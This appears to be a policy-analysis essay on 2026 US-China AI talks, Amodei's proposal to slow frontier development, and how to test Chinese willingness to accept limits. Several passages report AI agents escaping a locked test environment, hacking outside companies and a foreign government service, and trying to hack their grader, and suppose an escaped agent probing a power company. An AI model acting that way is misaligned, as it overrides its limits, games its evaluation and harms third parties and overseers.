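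At the summit, the two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Wang Zichen, at a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on officials and armed forces as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents' friendship.

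American officials were quick to set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That month he also resisted a call from the heads of leading AI companies for a slowdown.

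### The round that was due in November

On 10 November, in remarks prepared for a New York audience, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents and warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

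The testing proposal is close to what Singer recommended in May. It is also the most ambitious thing the Trump administration has suggested to Beijing on AI, since it would be a minimal form of common testing. Sharing methods is easier than sharing results, because neither government would have to tell the other what its companies' models can do.

China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Beijing may have agreed to them privately, or it may have agreed only to a dialogue and left Bessent to describe it as he liked.

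The November round probably did not take place as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, and by early December there was apparently no public report that AI delegations had met. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised exchange. The delegations may also have met privately, or the governments may have missed the deadline.

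By contrast, the Board of Trade, which the presidents also agreed on in May, held its first meeting on 13 November and is working through tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So the two governments can set up a joint body in six months when they care enough about its work.

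### Shenzhen: guardrails without a definition

The presidents met for the third time on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Headlines about an agreement on guardrails rest on these remarks, and by his account the two men did not discuss what the guardrails would be.

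On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that he also spoke of harmful elements that need careful management. His opposition to global regulation is compatible with "minimum guardrails" if he objects to rules made by international bodies but is open to a few made with Xi. Alternatively, the phrase may have been a courtesy after a friendly meeting. His reluctance in September makes the second reading more likely, but his statements change from month to month, and he might still accept a small agreement.

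Xi asked for more, but in equally general terms. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had made a similar appeal in Shanghai in July. Neither Xinhua's report nor the foreign ministry's account mentions guardrails or names a mechanism for achieving these aims.

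The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks to CNBC, in which he described the commitment in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
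- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing its target. The third would cover little more than the decision to start a war, which no government is known to be handing to a machine. All three go beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But in Lima both governments published the same sentence, while Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does not mention military AI.

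Bessent probably did not invent the agreement, since Chinese diplomats have said for years that weapons should remain under human control and Xi had no obvious reason to object. But Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into a military commitment. The commitment would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's current AI strategy. Until Beijing confirms it or one of the governments publishes a text, Bessent's statement is only an American account of a conversation, and weaker evidence than Lima.

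The table sets out what each government, or its officials and state media, made public about AI after the four rounds of talks.

| Talks | Both governments | Only the American side | Only the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI would follow | The aim of keeping models from nonstate actors | A formal announcement of a government dialogue |
| New York, September | AI was on the agenda | The proposal for incident alerts | The description of this as a first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
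| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, another round by November, an incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Nothing further on AI |
| Shenzhen, November | A general wish to cooperate | "Minimum guardrails"; humans in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

After May, nearly all the specific details come from American officials. A hawk could say that Beijing agrees to processes but avoids details. An advocate could answer that Trump's officials often announce more than anyone agreed to, and that a cautious government would confirm only what was on paper. The question of which reading is right arises for every row except the Washington one.

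### What would count as an incident?

Most of the incident channel remains to be designed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted immediately after the summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A week later, the headline of *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as one Washington had yet to propose. The presidents seem to have agreed to a channel before their officials had agreed how it would work. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what either government would have to report, or what should happen after an alert.

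In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the American proposal would require Washington to tell Beijing about such an incident. The incident sounds serious because an American model entered a foreign government's system without permission, but it did no known harm and did not involve China. Sedensky describes the proposal as covering incidents that could affect national security, but this description does not specify whose.

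Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He argues that without shared criteria, one government could also mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose an American agent escaped from a test and began probing a Chinese power company. An early call might calm things down, but only if Chinese officials believed it was an accident. They would be more likely to believe it if the two sides had already agreed how to identify an accident and had reported a few minor ones.

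Under a rule that lets each side decide which incidents are serious, either government could also stay silent about embarrassing ones, and the other would rarely find out. The main drawback of an incident channel is having to report accidents to a rival, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet accepted this in any form that the public can check.

### Nobody in charge on either side

In a mid-2026 analysis, Asia Society explains the slow progress without assuming bad faith. It argues that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with authority, a problem it calls the expertise-authority gap.

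No single American agency is responsible for AI. CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but only under voluntary agreements, and it cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has more power and plenty of technical skill, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to join a first round of talks with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead, although its main job is defending networks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. Bessent leads the diplomacy because he leads the trade talks, but his staff is small and his department has not traditionally done much on AI.

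China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator vets generative AI services, while other bodies handle industrial policy, research, policing, intelligence and the armed forces. No single body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over the rest. Several members of the Chinese safety association, CnAISDA, test models, but the association itself does not, so CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart.

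He Lifeng is the vice premier responsible for finance, commerce and the American trade talks. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has influence over the internet regulator. Both men outrank He Lifeng. Any promise He Lifeng made to Bessent about testing Chinese models would need their support and probably that of the security services.

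Asia Society also warns that the two sides could easily misunderstand each other. Chinese researchers say nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, which in Washington sounds like a request for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models, export controls and open-source policy off the agenda for now. They would also have each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts.

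Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither government wants those weapons to spread, while each suspects the other of hacking. China's official AI safety framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for such weapons and the loss of human control. Asia Society expects a year or two of work to produce at best a few technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, not an arms-control treaty.

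This account explains a good deal, and its warning about a channel without a process fits the position in November. But it probably treats weak institutions as a cause when they are partly a result. Governments build institutions, such as the Board of Trade, for the problems they take seriously. The White House itself weakened CAISI when it removed Burns over his former employer. Weak institutions do hinder the dialogue, but each government could do much to strengthen its own without waiting for the other.

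### Two versions of the claim

The events of 2026 contradict the simple version of the advocates' claim, that Washington refuses to talk and Beijing is waiting. The Trump administration suggested an AI channel before the Beijing summit, made a proposal in New York and set out an agenda in November. Both *a* (the chance of a serious American offer) and *c* (the chance of Chinese acceptance) were plainly high for a dialogue that year.

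The incident channel is a less certain case. Beijing said yes within a week. That is better evidence of willingness than anything in its own AI organisation's founding agreement, which did not ask members to report anything. But the offer does not define an incident, so it is not quite definite enough to be serious. Beijing has not yet accepted a duty to report anything, and Washington has not yet publicly asked it to. The obstacle to this channel is now mostly unfinished work by both governments.

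The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Washington will talk with China about AI but will not accept limits on it. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September and opposed global rules in November, and Kratsios took the same position. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. All this is evidence that *a* is low for a verified pause or any other rule that would slow American companies.

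These statements are not quite conclusive, because most of them do not address a mutual limit. Trump's worry that slowing down would help China catch up applies mainly to a slowdown by America alone. Global regulation is also different from a deal between two governments. Bessent comes closest to ruling out a mutual limit, since he treats the American lead as a safety measure in itself.

Even the narrower version gives no evidence about *c*. Xi had three meetings with Trump at which he could have proposed a limit, but the published accounts contain only his appeals for coordination and human control. He may have had good reasons to hold back, including a trade truce that was due to expire in January and a host who had just rejected a slowdown. He may also have proposed more in private. But these summits don't show that Beijing would go further than Washington, because Xi does not appear to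 have requested the limits that Trump refused.

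## The September 2026 proposal to slow AI development

Twelve days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly proposed that companies build frontier AI more slowly, first in America and other democracies and then, if possible, in China. Neither president is known to have asked this of the other. Trump dismissed the idea the next day, and the Chinese foreign ministry complained of fearmongering the day after that. This was the only episode of the period in which anyone put a slowdown itself to both governments, so it looks like the missing evidence about *c* near the top of the ladder. Its value as evidence depends on who made the proposal and on what terms.

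### A letter asking for brakes

The proposal followed several alarming announcements from AI companies, listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, and said its models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

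A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

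OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, it said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by Washington. Thezvi argues for the letter on the grounds that, without early groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or do so by much worse means.

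The signatories asked for very little. A government could fund research on slowing AI while developing it as fast as before, and none of the signatories promised to slow anything. But a verified pause is impossible without the tools such research could produce, so the request made sense for people who wanted to keep that option open. The signatories addressed their letter to Washington, so Beijing had no request to respond to.

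Within about six weeks, some of the same people were asking for the slowdown itself. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". The post had 172 million views when Mok quoted it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Mok thinks the uproar that followed had as much to do with Chinese competition and deadlock in Washington as with the technology. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned.

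### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is the escape of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

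Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" in a narrow sense, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. This ranks slightly below a verified pause on the ladder.

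The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
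3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators in the first step are supposed to make the other two steps verifiable. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. It is a good idea for American companies that trust the evaluator, but it is much harder to extend to China, because neither government has been willing to admit the other's inspectors and Amodei's outline of the third step includes no specific method for doing so.

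He also attached conditions that concern China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to bar sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the Chinese use of data centres abroad. If Washington did all this well, he expected China to slow down "enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

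Anthropic had already argued in May that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that a lead that large would help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. McGuire makes nearly the same argument about governments. In September Amodei added that America should slow down too.

### How to slow down and stay ahead

To see what it would take for America to slow down and keep its lead, suppose it is eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates, and companies in both countries have been improving their models at the same speed. If American companies then agreed to work at two-thirds of that speed for three years, they would make as much progress as they used to make in 24 months. Whether they still led, and by how much, would depend on how much progress Chinese companies made in those three years.

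| What happens in China | Chinese progress, in months at the old speed | Position after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their old speed | 36 | China leads by 4 months |
| Companies slow down as much as the Americans | 24 | America leads by 8 months |
| Tighter controls halve their speed | 18 | America leads by 14 months |

The speeds are invented, and the first row probably exaggerates the danger, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from if American development slowed. But that row shows why Amodei would not slow American development without also doing something about China. The second row is a mutual slowdown. The third is the closest to what he proposed, and it does not require China's consent.

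The essay's plan is a strange offer to China, because American companies would slow down at the second step and the chip controls would stay in place whether or not Beijing agreed to anything. The best reason for China to agree is probably that American companies would slow down further, and for longer, if they knew their Chinese rivals were doing the same, which would make a disaster less likely for everybody. But if the Chinese government suspects Americans of exaggerating the danger, it will not give up much to reduce it.

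### Saturday, Sunday, Monday

The first responses came from within the industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. That day, *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk of xAI writing "Dario is right". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

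This was closer to the first stage of David Krueger's plan, a conditional pause agreed by the companies' leaders, than most people would have predicted in March. It was still some way short, because Altman and Musk had only agreed with a blog post that didn't commit them to a date or a limit.

On Sunday, Trump played down the calls for his administration to step in, said that America was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", Castillo and Chan report. Five days earlier, his Treasury Secretary had ruled out a pause, saying that China would not join one.

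The Chinese government responded on Monday 14 September, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about the essay at a regular press conference. He said that all parties should work together on AI. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI ..." and that this was in nobody's interest.

The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. He says the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The quotation is second-hand, since Stan took it from the state newspaper Global Times, but it closely resembles the ministry's complaint about "AI hegemonism" when Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese companies.

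In these remarks, both ministries objected to what Amodei had said about China, but neither rejected the idea that AI should develop more slowly. The head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service, had also shown concern about the danger, recently calling for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". Such a system might only tighten the Party's control over AI at home, so the call for one is only slight evidence that Beijing would accept a limit agreed with Washington.

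### Containment or a sales pitch

The fullest Chinese reply appeared in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called Amodei's argument contradictory. Xiang said that Amodei accepts that a worldwide slowdown needs Chinese cooperation but also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead.

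Global Times chooses its experts to suit the government, but Xiang described the essay accurately. Amodei could reply that there is no contradiction, since countries often negotiate while trying to strengthen their position. American and Soviet negotiators did so for decades. That reply works if the other side can end the pressure by agreeing, but less well if the pressure would continue after an agreement.

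Two other people the newspaper interviewed suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's closed ones, so restrictions on Chinese companies would protect Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation. Liu added that long-term risks should be taken seriously.

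The newspaper found Americans who agreed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. The suspicion is reasonable, but a commercial motive would not make the dangers less real. Such a motive also does not easily explain why Amodei asked for limits on his own company's speed, or why competitors who would gain from Anthropic's embarrassment agreed with him.

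Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a personal blog post on 13 September that spread widely in China. He expects AI to match him in his own speciality within a year, but he keeps working on it. He writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models "would develop all the same", so he says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang 2026).

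Liu Shengyu is writing more about his career than about catastrophe, but he carries on because everyone else does, which is how someone in a Chinese laboratory would reason if they were willing to slow down provided others did too. He says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Amodei was therefore a poor messenger for a slowdown, even to a Chinese engineer who dislikes the race.

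Some Western critics thought so too. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in the Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labelling it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". The adviser cites research which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, but concedes that the research did not cover the leaders who would have to negotiate. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it, and notes that he had just told CBS he has "a hawkish position on China".

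In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a more careful objection. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger without demonstrating it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes strong enough to make those irrelevant, he asks why anyone should assume that the American government would still control it.

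The last question matters most here because, if nobody can control the most powerful systems, it makes little difference which country builds them first, and the case for preserving a lead becomes much weaker. Amodei presumably thinks that careful companies in the lead are more likely to build systems they can control. This view is defensible, but Beijing has no reason to share it.

### Did the essay test Beijing?

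Hawks can point out that the head of a leading American company asked for slower AI development and cooperation with China, most of his competitors agreed, and Beijing responded with accusations of fearmongering and hegemony. A government truly worried about runaway AI might have welcomed the first American executives to call for a slowdown, whatever it thought of their views on chips. Guo could have accepted the slowdown and rejected the chip controls in a single sentence, but did not, and neither ministry is reported to have suggested other terms.

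That is a fair criticism of Beijing, but the essay was a bad test because it was not a serious offer in the sense of the earlier model. Amodei could not commit the American government to anything, and the American president had already dismissed the idea by the time Guo spoke. The third step also lacked a speed limit, a starting date and a method of inspection, so even an eager Chinese government would have had no concrete terms to agree to.

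The terms alone were bad enough to explain a Chinese refusal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued in October that China will not agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten to "throttle" Chinese AI, and to use the threat to get a mutual deal. Salib would give up the throttling if Beijing agreed to pacing, whereas Amodei's plan would keep the controls even then.

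Salib's version is the better bargain and the better test. Washington would be hard to persuade, because it would have to give up part of the lead that Trump and Bessent say it must keep. A threat of this kind might also confirm the Chinese belief that talk of safety is a disguised attempt to contain China, as Xiang's remarks suggest.

The episode should lower an estimate of *c* only slightly. The essay described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and called for tighter export controls, so the Chinese government would probably have denounced it in much the same terms whether or not it would ever accept a fair mutual slowdown. The denunciation is therefore almost no evidence either way. The missing counter-offer is slightly stronger evidence that China would refuse a slowdown, because only a government willing to accept one had a reason to make a counter-offer.

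The episode is stronger evidence about Washington. Amodei was asking his own government for help with the second step, and it could have agreed, either outright or on the condition that China slowed too. Trump instead replied that the winner of the race wins everything. A president who believes that has little reason to offer a slowdown on any terms that China might accept.

But his reply did not address a mutual slowdown, and he did not oppose every part of the third step. Within two weeks his administration had agreed with Beijing on a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which requires anyone to slow down.

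### "But we should try"

At the end of November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He praised the White House for the incident channel and restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay is about American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

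He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This was the first restraint in the affair that required anyone to give something up, though six weeks is short compared with an eight-month lead. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies write to keep out competitors. Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris, and some Chinese commentators share it. Xiao Qian, for example, has made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

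In the November essay Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. A week later, on Sunday 6 December, he seemed to say something different, writing on X that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "yes, we should do it". In the same statement he called the chances of such a pause "very low" and especially doubted that one would last, but added that "we should try" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

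The two statements are compatible if the first was about America or the democracies stopping while China continued. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Anthropic's CEO was still warning against a delay by the United States alone. Even so, his emphasis had changed considerably. In September and November he had asked for a slower pace, but now he was willing to endorse a full stop, the highest rung of the ladder, if both countries stopped.

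AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he put the chances of China joining at "very low". In his own words, however, he was estimating the chance of a global pause, which depends on Washington making an offer as well as on Beijing accepting it. In the terms of the earlier model, he gave a low figure for *a* × *c* without saying which of the two was low. His doubt about keeping a pause in place concerns *k*, the chance that the parties comply, and could apply to either country.

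Hawks can reasonably ask why anyone should pursue something so unlikely. The usual answer, which the Center for American Progress also gave in September, is that asking has little downside and would at least produce some evidence. The downside is larger if Washington slows down in the meantime, but Amodei did not suggest that. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he preferred a broader set of measures, including national regulations, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation. The last two would fall mainly on China, so his plan kept the containment half that some people wanted him to drop.

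On 8 December, when asked about Amodei's comments, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and "a global governance framework based on broad consensus". She said governments must find the appropriate level of regulation and act promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". Beijing's tone was much milder than in September, with no reported mention of fearmongering, perhaps because this time the question was about a pause that would apply to everyone.

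Mao still neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. A framework based on broad consensus suggests the UN, where a pause would need the agreement of many governments that have no frontier AI to pause. Washington was not offering a pause either. The News International reports that Trump had rejected such calls on the grounds that restrictions would give China an edge. Mao could therefore have said, at almost no risk, that China would discuss a verifiable pause if the United States proposed one, but she did not say so in the remarks the newspaper quotes.

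## What a serious test of Chinese willingness would be

Critics are largely right that Beijing has given up nothing by showing openness on AI, and that nobody has tested that openness. Amodei's call for a slowdown came closest to a test, but he could not speak for Washington. A proper test needs an offer from the American government and a possible Chinese response that a government secretly opposed to limits would be unlikely to give.

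A Chinese signature would be evidence against McGuire's prediction that Beijing will refuse to sign, but not against Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that it will sign and then cheat. To persuade all three, a test would have to continue after the signing until inspectors had seen something a cheating government would want to hide.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations call a statement cheap talk if a government could make it just as easily without meaning it. Xi's appeals to keep AI under human control are cheap talk in this sense, whether or not he is sincere. A costly signal is an act that a government would avoid if its stated intention were false, because the act sacrifices something valuable, such as money, military advantage or a leader's reputation.

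Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the start that he cannot recover, for example to mobilise troops. A leader ties his hands by making a public commitment that will bring him punishment at home only if he breaks it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

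These ideas work best for threats. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that it is harder for a state to prove that it is friendly than to prove that it is willing to fight. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it intends to do later. His example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers could learn little about its plans from its good behaviour. Likewise, if China accepted a limit on AI while it was behind, it might only be avoiding American pressure until it caught up.

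Yoder adds that even sincere states may refuse to send costly signals, because doing so leaves them exposed. A sincere Chinese government could still be reluctant to show American inspectors where its chips are. Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Beijing might hold back a model because it feared losing control of it, or because the model criticised the Party. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) says that Chinese regulators have historically cared most about politically undesirable content.

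Tying hands is unlikely to help much here. Yoder notes that hawkish publics rarely punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to a rival. Xi faces no election and controls the press, so he would have even less to fear from breaking a promise to Washington. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful about costly signals in general, and finds that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will.

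A request that Beijing would find hard to accept could help show whether it would agree to a real limit. In an invented example, an analyst again puts the chance that it would at 0.30, and Washington asks Beijing to admit inspectors. A willing government would agree 40 times in 100, since even a sincere one has secrets to protect, and an unwilling government would agree 4 times in 100.

| Request | Estimate if Beijing agrees | Estimate if Beijing refuses |
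|---|---|---|
| Sign a text that requires nothing | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Admit inspectors | 0.81 | 0.21 |

If Beijing agreed to inspectors, that would nearly prove it is willing to reach an agreement on AI. A refusal would be only weak evidence that it is unwilling, so hawks who want a demanding test should be careful about what they conclude from it.

### What Beijing could do that would cost it something

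Several Chinese acts would be more convincing than another speech, though Washington could find a reason to doubt each of them.

| Chinese act | What Beijing would give up | Why Washington might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit American inspectors to large data centres | Secrecy about its chips, for as long as the visits continue | Beijing could keep other chips elsewhere |
| Delay a leading company's new model | Revenue, prestige and some ground in the race | The model might have been late anyway |
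| Report a serious AI accident promptly | Face, and clues about its weaknesses | Beijing would choose which accidents to report |
| Stop companies from publishing the weights of very capable models | Foreign users and influence | The companies might want to start charging for them |

Inspections are the most convincing test because Beijing would have to keep bearing their costs. CSET calls this an installment cost, and its examples include long-term verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centres. CSET also describes reducible costs, which a government incurs at the start but can recover later, such as spending on making models easier to interpret. Such spending would be welcome, but it is a poor test because Beijing would benefit from it even if it wanted no agreement.

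Incident reports are easier to ask for, since the two presidents have agreed to a channel. Washington would learn most from a report on an accident its intelligence agencies already knew about, because it could compare the report with the facts. A delay is the weakest of the four tests unless outsiders can see that training has stopped. Anthropic's six-week delay was a sacrifice of the kind this test requires, and a Chinese company could match it, but Americans would have to take the company's word for it.

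### Three ways to ask

Washington could propose a mutual pause with inspections, make a smaller conditional offer that lapses if Beijing refuses, or exchange safety methods without bargaining.

| | Mutual verified pause | Conditional offer that lapses | Safety in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington must offer first | Equal limits on American companies, and access to their data centres | One definite limit, which starts only when Beijing matches it | Advice on testing models |
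| What acceptance would reveal | Little at the signing, a great deal once inspections begin | Readiness to accept a short limit and some checking | Whether officials have thought seriously about the danger |
| What refusal would reveal | Dislike of the limit, the inspectors or the terms | Low willingness, if the terms were fair | Little interest even in cheap cooperation |
| What it costs if China cheats | Possibly the whole American lead | A few months of the lead | Some leaked know-how |

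One serious test would be a mutual verified pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest draft of such an agreement, set out article by article. It is far more detailed than earlier attempts such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Both borrow from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

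The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would work as follows:

1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that.
2. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before work starts.
3. Within 120 days, owners must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
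4. Governments must stop research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

People could keep using existing models. The fourth rule exists because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, so a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take little more than 10²², the level below which nobody checks.

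The draft is weaker as a test of Beijing because either government could veto an inspection of a suspicious undeclared site on its own territory. Inspectors can visit such a site only if the agreement's governing council approves by consensus, and at first the council's only members are the United States and China. A government that used its veto would look guilty, and the other would still have its spies, satellites and, as a last resort, the draft's permission to sabotage or attack the site. But hawks who worry about cheating would want a stronger right to inspect.

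Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead and that neither government is ready for it. They outline a route that starts with much smaller commitments. The presidents would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The governments would then report confidentially each year on their data centres, give advance notice of large training runs, and later allow trial inspections. Each step would be a small test of Beijing's willingness, and a failure at an early step would harm Washington much less than a failed treaty would.

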